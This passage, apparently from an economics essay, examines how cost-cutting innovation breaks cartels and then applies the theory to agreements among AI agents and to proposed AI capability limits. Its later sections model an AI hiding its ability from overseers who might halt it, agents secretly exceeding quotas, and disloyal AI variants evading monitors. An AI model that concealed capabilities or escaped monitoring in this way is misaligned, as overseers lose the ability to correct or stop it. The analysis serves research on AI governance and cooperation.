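For example, if A has a unit cost of 30 and B has a unit cost of 40, A earns 711 and B earns 278 when their agreement fails and they compete. If A then licenses its process to B for a one-time payment, B's unit cost also falls to 30, and competition would earn A only 544. B can now hurt A more by competing, so A's promise to keep to an agreement becomes more credible.

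The firms can then divide the market equally and earn 612.50 each. A needs a fee of at least about 99 a period to match what it would have earned without the licence, and B can afford to pay up to about 335. A fee between those amounts leaves both firms better off, even though A has given up its cost advantage.

If B pays a royalty of 10 on every unit, producing another unit still costs it 40, so it can't compete any harder than before. A would also collect royalties if the agreement broke down, and would earn about 878 under Cournot competition. The royalty therefore makes the threat of a breakdown even weaker. With a fixed fee, B has already paid and can compete at its new, lower cost.

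Eswaran (1994), in *Cross-Licensing of Competing Patents as a Facilitating Device*, examines firms that sell similar but not identical products and license their patents to each other, so that each can make the other's product. Both may refrain from doing so as long as they cooperate, because a firm that cheats can expect its rival to enter its main market.

The soda agreement worked similarly, although the companies did not exchange licences. UAC had a small ammonia-soda works, and Brunner Mond had tried to make chlorine. Neither venture was large enough at first to threaten the other company's main business, but each could be expanded until it did. UAC's ammonia-soda business became a real threat when the company opened Fleetwood.

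Royalties can support collusion in other ways. In the model in *Cross-Licensing and Competition* (Jeon and Lefouili, 2017), firms that can freely sign licences in pairs can sustain the same outcome as a monopoly, even when more firms are able to join a cross-licensing agreement. But *Optimal Cross-Licensing Arrangements* (2018) finds that royalties which help existing firms collude also weaken their incentive to sue new competitors over patents, so the firms may prefer to license each other for free.

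Licences can also contain a cartel's rules. Kovacic, Marshall and Meurer cite George Priest's account of how a patent owner could organize a cartel through its licences, since patent law gave it broad power over their terms. A licence can also set a quota. Hemingray, an American company, had a licence to make a set quantity of bottles, which had risen to 600,000 gross, or 86.4 million bottles, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio in *United States vs. Hartford-Empire Company* (1942).

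A licence only helps if the other members can use the process. The Guggenheims offered their process to the Chilean nitrate producers, but many were too small to build the expensive plants it required. The bottle makers could spread the cost of the Owens patents over ten years and install machines one at a time, which made the new technology much easier to share.

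## How often new technology has ended cartels, and two collapses with other causes

Cases such as bromine and soda show how a cheaper process can affect a cartel, but not how often one does. Several economists have counted the causes of cartel breakdowns and seldom list new technology among them. These counts are hard to interpret because a member's innovation can easily be counted under another cause.

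### What the counts show

In 1989 the economist James Griffin published a study of 54 international cartels. Summarizing it, Levenstein and Suslow report that technological change was decisive in ending four of them: rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate. Four out of 54 is 7.4%, but their summary table gives 9.3%, which would be five cartels. The difference may be because they drew on both Griffin's text and his table, which don't quite agree.

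The next table compares Griffin's figures with those from Suslow's own study of 71 cartel episodes between the world wars. Griffin often listed more than one cause for a cartel, so his percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of breakdown | Griffin | Suslow |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating and disagreement | 33.3% | 23.9% |
| Outside events, such as wars | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| New producers and substitutes | 33.3% | 15.5% |
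| Technological change | 9.3% | no separate figure |
| Antitrust indictment | included in outside events | 18.3% |

New producers ended just over a third of cartel episodes in the nineteen industries that Levenstein and Suslow compared, more than any other cause. Bargaining problems ended fewer episodes, but still far more than secret cheating did.

More recent cartels usually ended because of antitrust enforcement. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had prosecuted since 1990. Antitrust investigations ended 49 of them, and another 17 ended when a member applied for amnesty. The growth of outside producers ended seven, cheating ended six, and the cause was unknown for the other two. The paper's list of causes has no category for technology or bargaining.

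They also compared the cartels that lasted with those that didn't. About a third of the cartels had agreed in advance how members that sold too much would compensate the others. These cartels broke up on their own at about one-seventh the rate of similar cartels without such a plan. Cartels whose members had retaliated against cheating broke up at about four times the rate of those whose members hadn't. Levenstein and Suslow think that retaliation is often a symptom of a deeper disagreement about prices or market shares. But a compensation plan is meant for ordinary ups and downs in sales, and may not help much when one member's costs have fallen permanently.

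Even Griffin's four cases don't necessarily involve an innovation by a member. In nitrate, the greatest damage came from European chemical firms outside the Chilean association. For rubber, zinc and sulphur, Levenstein and Suslow name the industry but not the innovator, so we can't tell whether a member's cheaper process broke those cartels. They also mention that the rubber cartel of 1923 to 1928 had the highest markup in Griffin's sample, 400% over unit cost. At a price that high, anyone inside or outside the cartel can profit by finding a cheaper source or a substitute.

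### How a member's innovation can disappear from the counts

Suppose firm A finds a cheaper process and its old quota becomes too small. What a researcher later records as the cause of the breakdown depends on what A does next:

| What A does | Likely category |
|---|---|
| Secretly sells more than its quota | Cheating |
| Demands a larger quota and leaves when B refuses | Bargaining problem |
| Leaves early and keeps growing outside the cartel | Outside competition |
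| Reports the cartel in return for amnesty | Antitrust |
| Fights B, then forms a new cartel with different quotas | Outside event, in Griffin's study |

The last of these is possible because Griffin grouped cartel reorganizations with wars and government action. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that some of the reorganizations were really bargaining problems.

Researchers can avoid some of this by recording several causes. In their case studies, Levenstein and Suslow list both technological change and bargaining problems as causes of disruption in the bromine cartel, which fits Dow's story well. They list technology only where it disrupted collusion, so they don't list it for oil, where technology changed during the period they studied but didn't affect the cartel.

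In their study of 81 cartels, by contrast, they chose one main cause for each. This can leave out other important causes, as the cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, shows. The American company Monsanto refused to join and introduced a new liquid version of the product, and the cartel lost most of its effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc, a member that was already in trouble over vitamins, then gave the authorities evidence about methionine but kept quiet about another cartel that was still profitable. The authorities ended the methionine cartel, but an outsider's innovation had already made it hardly worth protecting.

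Amnesty applications can also hide a dispute between members. One maker of laminated tubes applied for amnesty because it wanted to enter the American market, which the cartel had closed to it. Shell reported the wax cartel in March 2005, a month after a meeting at which the members failed to agree on prices. Levenstein and Suslow argue that in such cases a member decides to leave the cartel and uses the authorities to do so.

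Griffin's four in 54 is therefore a poor estimate of how often a member's innovation ends a cartel. It is too high if the innovators were mostly outsiders, and too low if members' innovations were counted as cheating or disagreement. But a member can be dissatisfied without having found a cheaper process, as the German cement industry shows.

### German cement: a large new plant and a small share

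Germany's six largest cement producers ran a cartel from at least 1991 until 2002, when one of them, Readymix, broke openly with the others. Harrington and colleagues reconstructed the collapse from court documents and records of about 500,000 purchases by 36 customers.

The producers had divided the country into four regions and based most quotas on past market shares. In the east, where they had bought state-owned plants after reunification, they based quotas on each plant's share of capacity under the East German government.

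Readymix expected a long building boom in the east and invested heavily in a plant at Rüdersdorf, near Berlin. The plant's kiln capacity rose from 1.4 million tons a year in 1993 to 2.4 million in 1999, when it made up about 40% of Readymix's German capacity.

At first Readymix cheated in secret. Members reported their output to the industry's trade association, which let them check one another's sales. According to Dyckerhoff, another member, Readymix concealed about 4.0 million of the 10.4 million tons it produced at Rüdersdorf between 1993 and 1997. Readymix put the concealed amount at 2.9 million tons.

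When the others found out, Readymix returned to its quota to avoid a price war. It also compensated two of them, and gave one, Schwenk, 70,500 tons of its annual quota from 1999 to 2001. This left Readymix with less to sell, even though Rüdersdorf was already underused.

Demand then collapsed. Builders put up about 65,000 new buildings in eastern Germany in 1997 but 34,000 in 2002. In November 2001 Readymix announced that it would start supplying cement to its own concrete companies in southern Germany, which had been buying it from other cartel members. It did so in February 2002.

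Readymix also cut its list prices by about €32 a ton between the announcement and February. That put its list price for a common grade of cement at about €60 a ton, below the roughly €66 that customers had been paying after discounts under the cartel. Rivals could see list prices as easily as customers could. Harrington and colleagues conclude that Readymix wanted new customers quickly and had little hope that the cartel would survive.

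The other members responded mainly with larger discounts. The table shows how far prices after discounts had fallen from their level under the cartel.

| Year | Readymix (euros a ton) | Other members (euros a ton) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 19.5 lower | 8.7 lower |
| 2003 | 9.1 lower | 28.7 lower |
| 2004 | 16.1 lower | 21.3 lower |
| 2005 | 19.0 lower | 21.7 lower |

Over the whole period, prices were about €24 a ton lower than under the cartel, a fall of more than a third. Harrington and colleagues had too few customers in their data to tell whether Readymix gained market share, but its rivals were undercutting it within two years.

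The evidence does not suggest that Readymix had found a cheaper process. Harrington and colleagues treat the six producers' costs as comparable, and most of the large producers were modernizing or replacing their plants. But a cement kiln's cost per ton rises quickly when it runs below capacity, so Readymix had a strong reason to fill its new plant.

New capacity can break a quota even when unit costs stay the same. In the worked example, suppose A and B each have a unit cost of 40 and a plant that can make no more than their quota of 15 units, so neither can cheat. Now suppose A builds a plant that can make 22.5 units while B is still limited to 15. If A ignores its quota, it earns 506.25 instead of 450 in every period, because B cannot expand in response. If A has already paid for the plant, it should leave the cartel, however patient it is.

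Readymix was in a weaker position than A, because its rivals could respond and did. Harrington and colleagues point out that existing theory does not explain why a firm would join a cartel willingly and later break with it openly, at the risk of destroying it. The Readymix example suggests one possible answer, which is that the firm's alternatives have changed since it joined.

A cement producer in the cartel applied for amnesty at about the time the cartel collapsed, so a researcher who recorded only this final event would have wrongly classified the collapse as the result of antitrust enforcement.

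### Vitamin C: cheaper producers outside the cartel

A cheaper process played a part in the collapse of the vitamin C cartel, but producers outside the cartel introduced it. Roche, Takeda, E. Merck and BASF, which together had about 89% of the world market, fixed prices from January 1991 to August 1995. The price rose by more than 30%, although production costs hardly changed.

Researchers in China had meanwhile developed a two-step fermentation method that cost less than the established process and worked on a smaller scale. Chinese exports began to grow rapidly in 1992 with the government's encouragement, and more than 20 Chinese firms had entered the market by 1995.

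In *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, Igami and Sugaya (2017) calculated whether each cartel member would have earned more by keeping to its quota or by breaking it, the same comparison as in the worked example. The members exchanged sales figures every quarter and checked them against government statistics, so Igami and Sugaya assumed that a member that cheated would earn extra profit for three months, followed by Cournot competition forever.

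To make the comparison, they needed to know what the firms would have earned in situations that never happened. Lawsuits against the cartel had made Roche's cost data public, but the demand for vitamins was harder to measure. They solved this by looking at years without a cartel. Under Cournot competition, each firm expands until

P − c = s × q,

where P is the price, c is the firm's unit cost, q is its output and s is the amount by which one more unit lowers the price. Since they knew P, c and q, they could work out s. In the worked example, a price of 60, a unit cost of 40 and an output of 20 give an s of 1, which is correct.

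They could then calculate the most profitable price for the cartel. Actual prices were close to it in all four vitamin markets they studied, even though the method didn't guarantee a match. This makes the other estimates more believable.

Roche led the cartel but had the weakest reason to stay in it. Although its costs were low, it had given up part of its historical market share to persuade the others to join. Its quota was therefore too small for its strength, as A's quota is after A's discovery. Unlike A's, Roche's quota was too small from the start, and it was the market left over for the cartel that changed.

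Roche's incentive to collude was lowest in 1995 and 1996, when the cartel collapsed. In vitamin A, vitamin E and beta carotene, every member still had a reason to cooperate when the authorities intervened in 1999.

The exact timing of the collapse depends on the discount factor. Igami and Sugaya mostly used 0.7 a year, which is very low for a large company. They defend it by arguing that the division managers who ran the cartel may have cared more about their next bonus or promotion than about distant profits, and that the cartel could have ended at any time for other reasons. With a discount factor of 0.8 or 0.9, they would need to add a fixed cost of running the cartel to explain the collapse equally well. The contrast between vitamin C and the other three vitamins is probably better evidence for their account than the precise date.

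Chinese competition alone might not have been enough to end the cartel. Igami and Sugaya recalculated Roche's incentive as if demand had not weakened after 1994 but Chinese exports had still grown as they actually did, and found that the cartel could have survived beyond 1995. It could also have survived that year if demand had weakened but Chinese exports had stayed at their 1994 level, though Roche's incentive would have been smaller. Both calculations include the rapid Chinese growth from 1992 to 1994, so they don't measure the full effect of the new producers.

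The members were slow to adapt. Each year they set quotas assuming that Chinese supply would stay at the previous year's level. The leading producers also resisted changes to market shares because they feared that the negotiations would never end.

By 1995, however, better bargaining would probably not have helped the vitamin C cartel. Igami and Sugaya find that no new division of the quotas could have saved it. The producers no longer had enough extra profit to keep everyone in, whereas A and B in the worked example can both gain from new quotas. Sugaya explains in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Collusion Course* that bringing in the Chinese firms would have been very difficult because there were so many of them.

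A merger before the cartel began might have made a difference. Igami and Sugaya simulated what would have happened if Takeda had sold its vitamin business to BASF by 1990 instead of in 2001. In their simulation, the main effect was a larger quota for Roche, because the cartel based quotas on earlier sales.

In the worked example, three equal firms with unit costs of 40 would make 15 units each under Cournot competition. If two of them merged, the merged firm and the remaining one would make 20 each. The remaining firm's market share would rise from a third to a half, and so would its quota in a cartel that based quotas on past shares.

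For Roche in August 1995, the simulation gives these results:

| | Actual four firms ($ million) | After the merger ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Later loss if Roche breaks the agreement | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| Gain during the first three months | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Net incentive to stay | 0.1 | 5.9 |

With the merger, the cartel would have lasted at least until the authorities intervened in 1999. The average price in 1998 would have been $11.58 a kilogram instead of $9.81, an increase of 18%. If the three remaining firms had competed, the merger would have raised the price by less than 2%.

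Mergers do not always help a cartel, though. In *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, the published version of the study, Igami and Sugaya (2022) conclude that some other mergers could have made the vitamin C cartel even less stable. The effect depends on how much the firms' costs differ and on how many firms there are.

### Do cartels pay for the inventions that undo them?

High cartel prices helped to pay for Dow's expansion before it left the bromine pool. If cartels generally encourage research, they may often finance the inventions that later break them up.

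Kang's *Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation* (2025) covers all 461 price-fixing cases identified in the United States from 1975 to 2016, which involved 1,818 firms. Using difference-in-differences, as Asmat did for memory chips, Kang found a positive relationship between collusion and innovation. *The Upsides of Collusion and Concentration* (2020), a Truth on the Market blog post about an earlier version of the research, reports that firms had more patents and spent more on research while a cartel was running than before it formed.

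This is somewhat surprising if quotas are fixed, because a member that keeps to its quota gains less from a cheaper process than it would under competition, as the worked example showed. Cartel profits may leave members more money for research, or members may expect to use a cheaper process later to bargain for a larger quota or to leave the cartel.

Other evidence on cartels and innovation is less favorable. Levenstein and Suslow describe research by George Symeonidis on Britain, where a 1956 law led most registered cartels to abandon their agreements, but the number of innovations in research-intensive industries did not change. They also cite an argument that cartel members adopt new technology more slowly than newcomers, which gives outsiders another reason to enter. That fits the vitamin C cartel, which was still dividing up the market while a cheaper process was spreading in China.

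Even when collusion leads to more patents, the patents may not cover cheaper processes, and they can strengthen a cartel. Kovacic and colleagues present evidence consistent with chemical companies that repeatedly colluded using patents to coordinate prices and output, or to keep new producers out.

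## What a capability jump would do to an agreement among AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision. Suppose two agents, A and B, work for different owners and agree to divide something both can use, such as computing power (compute), tasks, customers or influence over a shared decision. Then A becomes much more capable than B. Each part of the cartel theory has a counterpart here:

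| In a cartel | In an agreement among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Quota | The share of compute, tasks, customers or influence that the agreement gives an agent |
| Unit cost | The compute, time and money an agent needs to complete one more task |
| Process innovation | A capability jump |
| Outside option | What an agent could achieve if the agreement ended and all competed |
| Punishment | Losses the others can impose, for instance by withholding help, taking customers or alerting the agent's owner |

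*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does. The theory requires agents to have preferences only in this sense, so it can apply to agents without feelings or conscious plans.

If the agents sell the same service under fixed quotas, the earlier numbers apply. Under Cournot competition, A has reason to leave the agreement once its cost per task falls by about 9%.

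Suppose instead that two agents have agreed to split 100 units of compute equally. If the agreement breaks down, the fight wastes 20 units and the agents win shares of the other 80 in proportion to their capability. Equally capable agents would get 40 each, so both prefer the agreement. If A is k times as capable as B, it can expect 80k/(k + 1) units from a fight, which is more than 50 once k is above about 1.67. If k is 4, A would get 64 and B would get 16. Both would then do better than fighting under any new division that gave A between 64 and 84 units.

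A also gets more work out of each unit of compute after its jump, but it gets that benefit whether or not it stays in the agreement. Its decision therefore depends on how much more compute it could win by leaving. If courts or owners reliably protected B's 50 units, A would have no reason to break the agreement even if it became ten times as capable.

Mohseni reaches a similar result for humans and AI. Suppose an AI that cares nothing for humans could keep a fraction θ of its productivity without their help, and that humans could destroy a fraction γ of what it could produce. It would then leave them at most a share 1 − θ + γ of resources. An AI that could do 90% of its work alone and would lose 5% in a conflict would give up at most 15%. Greater capability alone doesn't change this share, because it raises what the AI gets with and without a deal by the same proportion. If the same reasoning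 holds between agents, a capability jump threatens their agreement when it makes one of them less dependent on the others or harder to punish.

### A better algorithm

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithms have recently been the main source of progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Outsiders could use the models and still misjudge how Anthropic had made them.

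B would have similar trouble seeing A's new algorithm, but it could see A's results. A can prove its strength by passing a difficult test without explaining how. This costs less than Dow's price war and is safer than ADM's factory tour.

A test can't prove that an agent is weak, though, because the agent may hold back. Mohseni shows when a capable AI would hide its ability from humans who would halt it if they knew. If being allowed to continue is worth V to the AI, and the test catches concealment with probability η, the AI gains by hiding if the loss from hiding is less than (1 − η)V. With a V of 100 and a 30% chance of detection, it would hide if that loss were below 70. An AI with harmless goals would do the same if it valued continuing.

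A therefore has reason to reveal its jump if it expects the others to offer it a larger share. If it expects them to try to stop it, it has reason to keep quiet and perhaps to exceed its quota in secret.

The others may match an algorithm quickly, since a description or stolen code could be enough. A short-lived advantage is less dangerous to an agreement, because A may expect B to make the next discovery. A could also license the algorithm for a fixed fee, which helps sustain collusion in Lin's model. But B might want to inspect the algorithm before paying, and could then have little need to buy it.

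### More compute

Extra compute usually requires chips, buildings and electricity, so it should be slower to arrive and harder to hide than a new algorithm. The cement makers, similarly, could see Readymix's new plant at Rüdersdorf. Rivals that can buy the same chips have time to respond. The agents can also plan for gradual growth, as Roche and BASF did.

The exception is compute that an agent's owner already has. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that companies could move compute from other work back to improving their models, causing a spike in progress without any new data centers.

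B has more bargaining power if it controls chips that A can't get elsewhere. Mohseni finds that when several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, competition between them leaves each with no more than it would get without a deal. A coalition that controls the whole supply can ask for much more. An agreement among agents over compute would therefore be stronger if its members jointly controlled a scarce input.

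### Self-improvement

An agent that improves itself may keep pulling ahead, and more compute may speed this up. As with learning by doing in memory chip production, taking a larger share now makes the agent stronger later. Even if the other agents concede that share peacefully, the stronger agent can then demand more.

Suppose A is already twice as capable as B. A could expect 53.3 units from a fight, more than its old share of 50, so the two agree to split the compute 60–40. Now suppose that in each period an agent's capability grows by 1% for every unit of compute it has. A's capability grows by 60% and B's by 40%, so the ratio of A's capability to B's rises by about 14% every period.

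After four periods, A could get about 62 units by fighting, so it has reason to ask for more. If B agrees to a 70–30 split, A's lead grows faster, and after only three more periods A could get more than 70 by fighting. B then has to accept 80–20. A will never demand more than 80, because a fight would destroy the other 20 units, and that is the only reason B keeps them.

| Periods | A's compute | B's compute |
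|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 60 | 40 |
| 5–7 | 70 | 30 |
| 8 onwards | 80 | 20 |

B may prefer to fight at the start, while it can still expect 26.7 units. If a fight settles the division for good, B's choice depends on its discount factor δ. When δ is 0.9, giving way is worth about 287 to B and fighting is worth 267, so B gives way. When δ is 0.95, giving way is worth 497 and fighting 533, so B fights. Patience usually helps hold a cartel together, but here it makes B give more weight to its future weakness.

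This is the commitment problem again. If A could bind itself never to take more than 70 units, the patient B would get about 637 by staying and have no reason to fight. Even if the others saw each improvement as it happened, they might still be unable to trust any deal about the next one. They could match A only by improving just as fast, which is difficult once A has more compute.

### How sudden recent advances have been

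Tests of successive AI models provide some evidence of large jumps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can break into simulated company networks. The hardest of these networks, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

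AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute.

A pass-or-fail test can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps in a row. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time will complete about 82%. But an agreement can be sensitive to the same kind of threshold. An agent that goes from almost never winning a contest to usually winning it can expect to do much better outside the agreement than before, even if its improvement at each step was small.

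Another kind of evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Researchers measure its prediction errors by loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed OpenAI's scores for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

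In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), associates a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Members who renegotiated their agreement once a year might have kept up at the old rate, but at the new one the entire fall could easily happen between two renegotiations.

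The acceleration could have happened without AI starting to improve itself. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It may then have fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Most of OpenAI's progress then came from later stages of training.

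A backlog of delayed improvements disrupts an agreement almost as much as a new discovery does. The main difference is that a backlog runs out, so the other agents have less reason to fear that A will keep pulling ahead.

The leading company has also changed. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities started rising 90% faster in April 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this speed-up was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025, and Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. On this reading, each company made one similar jump at a different time. If members expect the lead to change again, a leader has some reason to accept an equal division, since it may be behind next year.

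Gains on tests may also overstate what an agent could gain by leaving an agreement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on benchmark scores with the length of tasks that AI completes inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. An agent that left because of a high test score might still need its partners for everyday work.

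### A proposal to limit capability

AI companies are discussing an agreement of their own. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

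The proposed limits are meant to ensure safety, whereas a cartel's purpose is profit, but the companies face a similar temptation because each could gain by advancing while the others held back. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Most of the cartels described earlier had at least set a first limit and decided who would check compliance.

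Choosing a measure is also hard. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and a simple perplexity score averages a model's error over these. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models make a total error of 100 on the same passage, one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 1.0, while one that splits it into 130 scores about 0.77. A limit on the unadjusted score would therefore stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees replied that they had made no specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Iraq's dispute with OPEC+ over how to measure its oil capacity suggests that members can still argue over adjustments that look technical.

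Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone. Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards them for good answers. Companies can shift the score by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on loss would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models illustrates the first problem:

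| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Chile's nitrate producers had a similar problem when they based quotas on capacity and firms installed machinery they didn't need.

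Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming the limit, in which a company trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model would then score infinitely badly on any text containing a Z, though it might be as capable as before. They expect auditors to catch such an obvious trick, but subtler ones would be harder to judge.

They are more concerned that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. A company that later broke the limit could apply them all at once and quickly get to where it would have been without the limit.

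Unused discoveries put pressure on an agreement, as the worked example shows. Suppose A finds a cheaper process but the agreement forbids A to use it. A still earns 450 under its quota of 15, while the profit it could earn under Cournot competition rises as before. A then has reason to leave once the new process would lower its unit cost by about 4.5%, compared with 9% if it could use the process inside the cartel. Each new discovery adds to the pressure.

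Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary slowdown would buy time. They would prefer one that also limited research on better pretraining algorithms. In cartel terms, that would prevent the innovation itself, so a member would gain less by leaving. Outsiders would have to follow the same rule, or they could undermine the agreement as the Chinese producers did the vitamin C cartel.

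### Coalitions with one member far ahead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate all the others. He thought this depended largely on how fast AI advanced compared with the gap between the leading projects. If the whole advance took days, a rival a few months behind would have no time to catch up. A small lead can therefore matter as much to an agreement as a large one if progress is fast enough.

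In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler considered the opposite danger, that AI systems might work together against their users. He argued that people could prevent this, partly by using systems that differ in knowledge and ability. Cartel history partly supports this, since unequal members often find it harder to agree. But Brunner Mond and its weaker rivals did agree, so differences in ability are not a reliable safeguard.

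*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies groups of agents that split the value of their joint work equally. A weak agent may want to join a strong one that would rather work alone, and the groups can then keep changing indefinitely. For example, suppose A can earn 10 alone and B can earn 2, but A is better at everything, so they still earn only 10 together. An equal split gives each of them 5, so B joins A, A leaves to work alone, and the cycle repeats.

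If their skills complemented each other and they could earn 13 together, they could agree on 10.5 for A and 2.5 for B. A would still reject an equal split, because it would get only 6.5. As in the bromine case, a fixed rule for dividing the proceeds can break up a partnership that is worth keeping.

Other writers expect the weaker side to act first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that if the United States tried to have AI improve itself very rapidly, Russia might threaten nuclear war, or the United States and China might sabotage each other's AI projects. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions the theory that Germany's fear of a rising Russia helped cause the First World War. B has the same motives when A is improving itself, though states can do far more damage to one another than firms can.

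Speed could make such conflicts harder to settle. According to *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), AI systems can make changes in days that take an organization months, and more capable systems may destabilize existing arrangements faster because they exploit opportunities better. If A can act within days but B's owner takes months to approve a response, A can profit from cheating for months before B responds.

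### Where agents differ from firms

Rivals can't read a manager's mind, but they might be able to inspect an agent's code or test a copy of it. If B could verify that A would never demand more than 70 units, the fight in the example above would be unnecessary. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes such commitments as a natural answer to mistrust between agents. It also warns that agents might race to make incompatible commitments, each hoping the other will have to give way.

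Inspection doesn't yet work well enough for this. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), on how a country with vastly superior AI could reassure others, lists verifying claims about AI systems among the unsolved technical problems. Training sometimes fails to produce the intended behavior, so even an honest owner might be unable to guarantee what an agent will do. Measuring ability is also becoming harder, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Mohseni adds that a commitment device may have to bind a party that later learns to get around it. The weaker side will also get better terms if the two sides agree on them before the balance of power shifts.

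Unlike cartel members, agents can also be copied. If B's owner gets a copy of the improved A, the capability gap disappears at once. But copying can also spread variants of an agent that ignore agreements. Mohseni studies AI variants that multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, some of which leave a share to humans while others leave nothing. Those that leave nothing spread if their average penalty is smaller than the share the others give up.

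The same arithmetic applies to resources that an agreement reserves for other agents. If loyal variants give up 20% of their resources, and disloyal ones lose half of theirs when caught, monitors must catch at least 40% of the disloyal variants. If the monitors come from the same population, widespread disloyalty weakens enforcement. Suppose monitors catch 80% when disloyal variants are rare, and this rate falls in proportion to the loyal share of the population. Once more than half of the population is disloyal, the rate drops below 40% and disloyal variants take over.

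Agents with the same goal may not need quotas. If A and B in the worked example cared only about their total profit, the cheaper producer would make everything and the other would have no reason to object. A capability jump would then change who did the work without causing a dispute. But copies of the same model are still rivals if each tries to enrich a different owner.

Human owners make the biggest difference, because an owner can forbid an agreement, switch the agent off or keep the gains from its jump. Many jumps would also come from the owner replacing the old model with a new one, which might not keep the old model's promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that agents may attract little trust by default, partly because their deployers can create and destroy them so easily.

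Frequent replacement can make an agent less willing to cooperate even before any jump. Suppose an agent has a δ of 0.95 but a 30% chance of being replaced each period, and does not care what its successor earns. Its effective δ is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is above the 0.53 needed to sustain the original cartel, but below the 0.74 that A needs once its unit cost has fallen by 5%, from 40 to 38.

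## Experiments with AI agents that collude and differ in cost or ability

Researchers have let AI agents compete in many simulated markets, sometimes with unequal costs or ability. A direct test of the theory would need to change one agent's costs or ability partway through, and no published experiment seems to have done this. The existing experiments do show whether unequal agents can collude and who gains most when they do.

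### Programs that learn prices by trial and error

The best-known experiment predates today's language models. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied programs that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered what both firms had charged in the previous period. It kept a score for every price in each of the 225 possible situations, and after each period it updated the score of the price it had just charged:

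new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation),

where α is the learning rate, 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95. The programs picked prices at random at first and relied more on their scores as time went on. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

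Each firm had a unit cost of 1. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, while a price of about 1.92 would have maximized the firms' joint profit. Over 1,000 sessions, the programs earned on average 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought.

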